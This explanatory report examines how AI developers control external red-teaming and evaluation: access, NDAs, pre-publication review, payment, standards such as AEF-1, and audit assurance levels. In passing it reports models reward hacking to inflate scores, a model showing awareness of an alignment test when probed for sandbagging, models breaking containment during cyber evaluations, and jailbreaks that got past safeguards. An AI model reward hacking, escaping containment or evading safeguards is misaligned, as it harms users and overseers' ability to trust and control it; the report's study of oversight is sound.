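# Power asymmetries between AI developers and external red-teamers

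## Who tests AI models from outside, and how the work is arranged

In AI, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully or break its safeguards, to find weaknesses. A red-teamer might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide text on a web page to hijack an AI agent that reads the page. Developers, the companies that build the models, use both their own staff and outsiders for this work. An external tester is anyone outside the developer who tests its models, paid or unpaid, invited or not. The developer owns the system and usually decides who may test it, which version they see, what they may publish and whether their findings count as failures.

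*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to military war games in which "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", red because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Cybersecurity borrowed the term for break-ins that the owner of a computer system has agreed to. The practice is fairly mature in that field, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. The term is less clearly defined in AI. The workshop's participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but acknowledged that no best practices exist and that even what it means to "break" a model depends on the context. Someone therefore has to define it for each exercise. The definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI assumed the developer's involvement, describing testing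 "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI".

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

People often use "red-teaming" for work that has a different purpose. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures how well the model's protections withstand attack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the two as separate claims that need separate set-ups. Capability evaluators want to avoid refusals and may need a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, whereas safeguard testers need the protections switched on.

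*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a paper by Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, explains that a benchmark puts the same predetermined prompts to every model so that observers can compare the scores. Red-teamers instead change their prompts as they learn what works, which makes their results much harder to compare.

Developers also ask outsiders for their judgement. In what OpenAI calls expert probing, specialists try a model on problems from their own field and report how useful it was. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company gave a panel a helpful-only model and asked its members to try their own biological scenarios, then score how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red-teaming, a term the company uses for stress-testing particular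 safeguards. The same post describes methodology review, in which outsiders assess the developer's tests without running any themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it the way a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. It then asked outside assessors to critique the method and results, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major labs could repeat the experiment. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

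An audit is the broadest of these activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor would examine the company's models, how it guards them, and how it makes safety decisions. Red-teaming can contribute to an audit but cannot replace one because, as CSET points out, finding weaknesses can never prove that there are no others.

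### The testers and their terms

*Organization Matters* (2025) drew on 15 red-teaming practitioners: six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two had joined government projects. What outsiders are given and what they sign depend a great deal on how they come to do the testing.

Evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have staff who test models from several developers, and they tend to get the deepest access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and a selection of its own test results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology also got versions without safety mitigations. Several others could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from ordinary users.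 In return, the organisations sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what the developer defines as confidential, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. This review may lead to redaction, the removal of material from a report at the developer's request.

Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, write that the two sides almost always negotiate these contracts privately and from scratch, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a body of third-party evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for independent evaluation.

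Timing has also been contentious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In the newest arrangement, an embedded assessor from an evaluation organisation works on a developer's premises and in its systems for a set period. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had spoken of.

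Contracted experts bring knowledge of a field, and many have no background in AI. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it asked for people in chemistry, law, child safety, linguistics and about two dozen other subjects. The company would pick members for each project and pay them for their time, which might be as little as five hours a year. Members would work under an NDA, and OpenAI warned applicants that a project might stay confidential indefinitely. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a looser arrangement at Microsoft, the External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

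Gig workers do similar tasks through a platform, often without dealing directly with the developer. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them were helping to train language models, for instance by writing prompts or rating outputs. Only some of this kind of work is red-teaming. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that Anthropic has used crowd workers to try to make its systems produce harmful content. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes one instruction from that exercise, which was simply to "make the AI behave badly".

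Bounty hunters earn prizes through bug bounties and contests. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws that meet published rules, and a contest is the same kind of offer with a closing date. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened a contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with $300,000 in prizes. Contestants hide instructions in material that an AI agent will come across during a task. Everyone on the public site attacks a model with its guardrails on, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, for which it vets participants and has them sign NDAs.

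Volunteers at public events get the least time with a model and usually have the least training. CSET argues that these events widen the range of testers and reach ordinary users, who otherwise have few ways to tell a developer how its model behaves. Organisers may offer prize money or appeal to people's wish to make AI safer.

Finally, some researchers test without permission. They use an ordinary account or a paid connection to the model, and have agreed only to the developer's terms of use. They have not signed an NDA, so the developer cannot use one to block publication of their findings, but it can close their accounts. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lost access to OpenAI's models in the middle of a red-teaming evaluation. That risk would be lower under a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith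 and follow stated rules.

### A commissioned exercise, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public description of how a developer runs a red-teaming exercise with invited outsiders. It is the company's own account and covers its practice from the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 up to November 2024.

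A campaign begins with questions about what the model might newly be able to do and who could misuse it. OpenAI's internal teams generally answer first, because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. Their answers shape the choice of testers. For GPT-4, the company prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it looked more for people who understood misinformation and biased imagery. Testers can refine or expand the list of questions once they start, but others have already drawn up the plan.

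Next, OpenAI chooses which version of the model to give testers. A snapshot without safety mitigations can reveal raw abilities early enough to influence later training, but it is awkward to use, and the results may be obsolete by launch. A version with partial mitigations lets testers see whether the model refuses what it should. A later version adds the filters and monitors around the model. Only the released product fully matches what users get, but testing it means waiting until they already have access. These trade-offs are technical, but the choice of version also determines what a tester can learn, since someone who sees only the guarded model cannot easily tell whether a dangerous ability is missing or blocked. CSET suggests also giving testers an unguarded version whenever the aim is to judge the guardrails.

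OpenAI then chooses the interface through which testers use the model. An API lets them run hundreds of attacks. The consumer product lets them test the model as ordinary people will use it. A purpose-built feedback platform can display several answers side by side, but an interface designed for labelling data steers testers into set tasks and leaves less room to explore.

OpenAI also writes the instructions that testers receive with their access. These may describe the model and its known limits, the existing safeguards, the risks that matter most and how to record results. The company often leaves them open-ended for exploratory work, but for structured work it may name both the domain and the kind of attacker to imagine. Together, the access and instructions define the scope of a test, meaning the models, risks, methods and time it may cover. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming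 exercises and methods and found that instructions varied widely on thirteen dimensions. They conclude that the instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can reveal.

Testers have the most freedom during the testing itself, when they write the attacks, decide which leads to follow and record what happens. OpenAI usually sets the format of the record, which includes the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a risk level and the tester's reasons for the rating.

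After the campaign, OpenAI's teams make the final judgment on the rated examples. They check whether an existing policy covers each one and, if so, whether the output violates it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe or acceptable. They say that OpenAI considers the results carefully, but they describe no procedure for testers to contest the outcome.

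Findings that survive this sorting can lead to a fix. Testers of an early DALL-E system found "visual synonyms", a way of asking for sexual images that got past the existing defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Testers of GPT-4o found the model imitating the user's voice without being asked, which led to new mitigations and to tests for deviations from the preset voice. Other findings become automated tests, so the company keeps benefiting from the testers' work long after they have left. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took the red-teamers' prompts in selected areas, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke policy.

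The developer also chooses what to tell the public. OpenAI has reported its red-teaming mainly in system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests and risks. The paper describes such disclosure as something a developer "might choose" to do. But it also says that red-teaming needs externally specified thresholds and practices of accountability for the risks it discovers, which OpenAI's procedure does not supply.

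### Five decisions and an unequal bargain

Apart from the attacks themselves, nearly every step in that procedure belongs to the developer. The choices that matter most for the value of a test come down to five:

1. **Access and scope:** which model and version the tester gets, for how long, and which risks and methods the test may cover.
2. **Publication:** what the tester may say in public, when, and after whose review.
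3. **The verdict:** whether a finding counts as a failure and whether anyone must act on it.
4. **Payment:** who pays the tester, how much and for what.
5. **Permission:** whether a person may test the model at all without risking a suspended account or a lawsuit.

Power over these decisions is asymmetric when one side can easily refuse, end or redefine the arrangement and the other cannot. OpenAI could pass over one member of its 2023 network and call on another, but the member who was passed over had no other way to get access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Even a technical update can redefine the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes change a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. Either change sets back an evaluator who may have had only days to begin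 with. A developer can also make larger changes to the terms on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Even if a developer acts in good faith and never makes a threat, evaluators who depend on its goodwill for access to the next model have a reason to be accommodating.

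External testers have some bargaining power, partly because their expertise is scarce. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to red-team the leading models had shrunk as attacks came to require more technical skill. Testers also benefit from a reputation for independence. OpenAI says it invites outsiders partly because independent assessment reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, and testers can provide that only if people believe they are independent. A respected organisation can therefore do some damage by declining to take part. It may have more leverage now that companies including Anthropic have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

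That leverage is very unevenly spread. Some evaluation organisations decline OpenAI's money but still test its models, which suggests that they have other funding. A gig worker who refuses a task, or a contestant who leaves because they dislike the rules, is usually replaced. Even well-known testers lose something by declining an invitation, because early access is valuable. Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives red-teamers an unfair head start in research or business.

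## The developers' case for controlling outside tests

The companies that build the leading models generally accept that outsiders should test those models. OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it from blind spots and from confirming what its own staff already believe. But the companies argue that the developer should set the terms of the tests, because it knows the system best, holds secrets that others want, and is responsible for the product.

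The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view of when outside assessment is worthwhile. The Forum's members develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the report describes approaches that they use or have considered. Outsiders may confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning. They may also examine a safety claim with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, or supply expertise and labour that the company lacks.

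The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold of dangerous capability, when the company relies on a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, it thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. Few organisations can do outside assessments rigorously and securely, which is one reason to focus their work where the danger is greatest. However, the developer's internal team typically measures how close a model is to a threshold. If that team underestimates the model, the company may also skip the outside test that would have exposed the mistake.

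Scarcity can explain why a company does not invite outsiders to test everything, but developers need other arguments to justify controlling what invited testers see and publish.

### Protecting unreleased models and trade secrets

People who test a model before release learn things that rivals and criminals would like to know. They may see what an unannounced product can do, or read raw chains of thought that a competitor could use to train its own model. Some handle a helpful-only model. Each developer also has to trust evaluation organisations not to pass its secrets to other developers whose models they test. Every organisation with access gives intruders another network to attack.

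The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after proving they can protect it. OpenAI says that by default it provides models and information meant to be public or ready for release, and that it gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

A model under test can cause a security problem. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual data transfers during cybersecurity evaluations involving OpenAI models. A server involved in the activity was hosting code for attacking computers on the public internet, although the set-up did not work. The institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The next day Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, told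 OpenAI about another incident.

After incidents like these, a developer can reasonably inspect a tester's security before handing over a powerful model. It can also insist that the most sensitive work happen on its premises, as in the secure environment described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But the incidents are a poor reason to keep outsiders away altogether. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the breach in which OpenAI's models broke containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Secure premises can even widen access, since a company can show people things there that it wouldn't send them.

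The need for secrecy also supports NDAs and a review that removes trade secrets from a report. It does not support a veto over conclusions, because testers can report that the safeguards failed without revealing how the company built them. Publishing a conclusion about an unannounced model does reveal that the model exists and something about what it can do, but that is a reason to delay publication until the model is announced or released.

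Evaluators accept much of this case. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation agreed in November 2026 that OpenAI could read its report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It also let OpenAI screen its staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce kept editorial control, and it may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar agreement, in which the evaluators accept limited access and OpenAI lets them explain those limits to the public. That permission matters because "non-public information" is much broader than trade secrets and could cover nearly everything an assessor sees inside a company.

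### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some test results would be dangerous if leaked, even if they contained no commercial secrets. An expert who tests a helpful-only model on biology may end up with usable instructions for making a weapon. Someone who defeats a model's safeguards has a technique that others can copy. The Frontier Model Forum adds that detailed documents about a company's defences could help people bypass those defences, so even a reviewer who never attacks the model may hold dangerous material.

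The developers' strongest reason for reading a red-teamer's report before the public does is probably that nobody can withdraw harmful instructions once they are online. A company can sometimes block a published attack on its own model, but the same attack may also work on models from other developers, who have had no warning.

Even so, a report can usually describe an attack's results without giving the method. UK AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI has publicly reported that the jailbreak worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests the company had supplied, and that the testers used its coding agent, Codex, to build software that kept the bypass in place from one turn to the next. OpenAI's account omits the bypass itself, so readers can learn that the safeguards failed,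 and how badly, without being able to repeat the attack. Attackers do learn that success is possible, which may encourage further attempts, but this justifies a short delay in publication at most.

The danger of publishing some findings also doesn't justify letting the developer alone decide which ones are too dangerous to publish. A company with a product to sell may be tempted to class an embarrassing finding as hazardous. A biosecurity specialist or a government agency could make the same judgment without that temptation, and might know more about the weapon involved.

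### Time to fix a flaw

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product commonly tells its maker first and publishes later, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw while users are still exposed. OpenAI wants a similar arrangement for AI. Constantin reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 include a delay between telling the developer and publishing.

Private reports do lead to fixes. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities and examined its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, this work led to concrete improvements in the company's systems.

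Knowing when a model is fixed is difficult. A programmer can often patch a software vulnerability, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training a model to behave better often changes it only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible. A developer could work on a jailbreak in good faith for months and still not eliminate it. If the tester has to wait for a complete repair, the report may never appear. The repair argument therefore supports private notice to the developer and a delay in publication with a fixed end.

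When OpenAI finds a flaw in another company's software, its policy is to report it privately at first and normally to wait for the vendor's consent before publishing. But OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if publication is necessary to protect OpenAI, its customers or the public interest. An outside tester with the same exceptions could publish over a developer's objection.

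Many findings also describe no vulnerability to fix. An assessor might conclude, for example, that a company ignored its own safety conditions during training, or that its biology test was too easy to give useful information. An attacker could do little with either conclusion, so delaying the report would protect the company's reputation but not its users. A delay past the launch could also do harm, because customers and regulators couldn't act on the report before the model was in use.

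### Results that outsiders may misread

Developers also argue that testers without inside knowledge can misjudge a model. Good evidence supports this, and much of it concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a task grows longer. Someone who tested the model without compaction would underestimate it.

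Results also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) the test allows. In a UK AISI evaluation of the same general kind, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A report that presented the score at 10 million tokens as the limit of the model's ability would have badly understated that ability.

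Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

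A tester who sees only a model's answers can miss reasons to be cautious about a reassuring result. To see whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, Apollo Research told it that high scores might lead its developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn the skill being tested. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it was aware of an alignment test.

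These cases support consultation before publication. A developer can point out a wrong setting or an unsolvable task and advise testers on getting the best performance from its model. OpenAI says it now shares such advice and asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex.

These cases do not show that the developer should approve the text. The lower figure for GPT-5.4 came from METR's own evaluation, and Apollo Research could qualify its result because OpenAI had let it read the model's reasoning. When outsiders lack context, the obvious remedy is to give them more. Developers also make mistakes, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that errors in a company's original tests may emerge when someone else tries to repeat them.

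OpenAI requires assessors to get its approval before they publish, and that approval covers factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Giving the company a right to comment, and to publish a reply beside the report, would deal with most factual errors. The approval requirement also gives OpenAI the last word on questions of judgment. For example, OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe an attack would be. That may be true, but a developer does not learn from building a model how much a criminal group would spend.

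### Responsibility for the release

Finally, the developer is responsible for what it sells. The Next Web notes that, since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and assess systemic risks. A provider cannot meet these duties by citing an outsider's opinion. An outside evaluator would not normally bear the losses from blocking a useful product, and might bear little of the blame for wrongly clearing a dangerous one.

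The decision also depends on information that no single tester has. A developer has to combine its own results with those of several assessors, and consider who will use the model and what safeguards will surround it. The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise has separate sections on determining whether a risk is acceptable and on input from external experts.

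This is a good argument against giving a private evaluator a veto over release, but a much weaker one for controlling the evaluator's findings. A company's directors are responsible for its accounts, but they do not write the auditor's opinion, because investors use that opinion to judge the directors. A developer that controlled the evidence about its own decisions would be responsible mainly in name. Legal responsibility also does not make the developer bear all the risk, since a serious failure could cause far more harm than the company could pay for.

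OpenAI's September 2026 document suggests a way to divide the work. Constantin explains that it is based on safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. For each claim, the developer should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. The Forum's report gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A safety case then combines the claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the uncertainties and the remaining risk.

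The first of the document's four areas is independent review of the safety cases, from training through to public release. OpenAI expects assessors to take different parts according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions of the safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting round restrictions. Another area is the safeguards. Testers would have "grey box" access, which generally means partial knowledge of how a system works inside, and would check whether the safeguards survive jailbreaks and stop the model giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology.

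Under this arrangement the developer makes the claim, outsiders test it, and the developer still decides whether to release the model. A company that commits to a claim before the test will find it harder to dismiss a bad result afterwards. But because the company writes the claims, a risk it never mentions could go unexamined. To guard against this, the document says that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed" and "reach their own conclusions" about the safeguards.

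On those terms, even OpenAI's case for developer control lets the assessor draw the conclusions. The company would have time to make repairs and could request redactions, but that does not settle what happens if the assessor refuses a request. Ten days earlier, according to The Next Web, chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators the right to publish their findings. When OpenAI announced its plans for earlier testing, it had not named a partner or set access terms.

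## The evaluators' case for guaranteed access and editorial control

Many evaluation organisations want to keep working with developers but not to depend on their goodwill. They want a contract, and eventually a common standard, to settle in advance what they may see and who has the last word on the report. Their main argument is about what a favourable test result can tell someone who has no access to the model:

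1. People outside the company cannot inspect a closed model for themselves, so they rely on what testers report.
2. A favourable report is good evidence only if an unfavourable one would probably have appeared had the model been dangerous.
3. An unfavourable report appears only if the tester can find the problem and can then publish it.
4. A developer that may restrict access or block publication as it pleases can prevent both, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has.
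5. Therefore, a favourable report should reassure the public only if the tester had adequate access and editorial control, and the public knows it.

Evaluators need both access and editorial control, because neither can make up for a complete lack of the other. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and a tester with good access finds four in five of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the tester publishes every finding, a model with no bad report has a one in six chance of being flawed. If the developer blocks half of the bad reports, that chance rises to three in eight. It is also three in eight if the tester publishes everything but has such poor access that they find only two in five flaws. If the developer blocks every bad report, the chance is one half, the same as before the test, no matter how skilled the tester is.

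The argument applies when developers use outside tests to reassure the public, as they do when they cite them in system cards. A company that wanted only to find and fix flaws could accept all five steps of the argument and still keep its restrictions.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators must be able to run their tests and keep repeating them over time. It examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding or model access behind it had at most partial independence. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run tests, but the paper also documents an actual division of labour between designing tests and running them. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks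 about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote AEF-1, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research institute RAND and a Princeton University project among the other founding members, and says the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own field, and they would benefit if developers had to provide more time and access.

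The standard is a checklist for a single evaluation. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology and how well their safeguards work, helped develop the standard and has explained how it meets each part.

To be independent, evaluators must minimise conflicts of interest and have what the standard calls analytic autonomy. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results and discloses who, if anyone, paid for a test. It does let some companies cover its costs, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes as a possible source of conflicts. SecureBio also chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, which gives them much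 less power than OpenAI has through its approval process.

**Access and resources.** As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access (the freedom to ask the model anything) and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Apollo Research would add earlier checkpoints, because it considers testing the final one too late.

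SecureBio publishes which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the results, and which versions of the model it used and for how long. It withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by checking against an existing list, the BioTIER refusal set, and it may also consult people from universities, civil society and government. The developer does not decide what counts as hazardous, and may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

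SecureBio can still test a model when its conditions for access are not met. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess some aspect of the model, its public report says so and explains how this likely affected its judgement of the risk.

An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 alone but cannot make a developer comply. Adan and colleagues also point out that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing, so it does little for organisations that no developer invites. An evaluator's main means of enforcement is to refuse the work. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. It may hold back a report on an unfixed vulnerability, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm.

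### The open letter of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside organisations to work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, welcomed the idea and set five conditions for it.

To keep embedded organisations independent, no frontier company should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to share where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

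The letter's third condition is transparency. Companies should limit their NDAs, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and allow them to publish findings and evidence. Companies should complete any redactions within a set time and make them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety. The last two grounds could justify many redactions, and the letter does not name anyone to rule on disputed ones.

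Fourth, evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. The main weakness of any contractual right to publish is that an evaluator who expects to lose the next contract may never use it. Finally, embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff, but not sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

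More than 100 people had signed the letter when the Forum published it, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI also signed, and organisations like theirs stand to gain from the work. Everyone signed in a personal capacity.

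The signatories call embedding a complement to wider public transparency and other forms of researcher access. One signatory, Rumman Chowdhury, also co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, who worry that embedding will make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal.

### Auditing the whole company

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues published a more ambitious auditing proposal in January 2026. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the same month. Under the proposal, auditors would judge a company by its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Red-teaming would be a core part of the work on misuse and security.

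The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. Auditors might test the main product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company might loosen a filter or add a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company with a well-protected public product may still fail to guard the model's weights. To catch such problems, auditors would need records of how the company uses its computing power, as well as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

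Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought, some internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
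| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
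| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

Readers can use the grades to judge how much confidence to place in a favourable result. An auditor at AAL-1 who finds nothing wrong has ruled out glaring problems in one system, but has largely accepted the company's statements without verifying them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the top two levels would cost several million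 dollars a year.

### Saying what one could not see

Even under good terms, a developer will sometimes refuse a request. When that happens, evaluators want at least the right to tell the public. A report might state that the testers had a model for five days, could not read its chain of thought and never saw a version without filters. This reveals hardly anything a competitor could use, so a developer would find it difficult to object on grounds of secrecy.

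Readers need this information to interpret the result. In the numerical example, the public could work out the chance of a hidden flaw only because it knew how many flaws the tester would find and how many reports the developer would block. Without some idea of both, a reader cannot tell a safe model from a poorly tested one. Disclosure also means the developer gains less from restricting a test, because it can no longer do so and still get full credit for passing.

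Evaluators disagree about how an audit should treat withheld information. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome, reported separately from passes and failures, so that a company cannot improve its result by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow, with an independent process to resolve disputes. Until such a process exists, Kalkar and colleagues' approach seems fairer, because a company may have a sound reason for refusing that it cannot explain publicly. Its drawback is that a developer expecting to fail would have a reason to withhold information, since "insufficient evidence" is a better result than failure.

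The fallback also has weaknesses. Evaluators can report only the limits they know about, and may never learn that a more dangerous internal model exists. If every report carries the same list of caveats, readers will start to skip the list. The right to report limits also has to be in the contract from the beginning, since an NDA that covers the terms of access would otherwise forbid evaluators to describe them.

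### The security objection

Evaluators accept the developers' point that deep access creates a security risk, though that risk has little bearing on who chooses the methods. They point to industries that manage the risk while letting outsiders examine valuable secrets. Before a merger, a small "clean team" may study a company's confidential records in an isolated environment, while colleagues who could exploit the information are kept out. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as working on company premises, monitoring devices, and splitting an audit so that no one group sees everything. Auditors who mishandled information would face legal and professional penalties.

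Both sides say that evaluators should get only the access they need, but they disagree about who should decide how much that is. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as something its member companies arrange "where appropriate". Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list the information it needs in a plan before testing starts. A separate oversight body would check that the request was proportionate and that the evaluator's security was good enough. A company that objected could propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make the final decision. The company could not use security checks to withhold essential evidence or suppress a finding.

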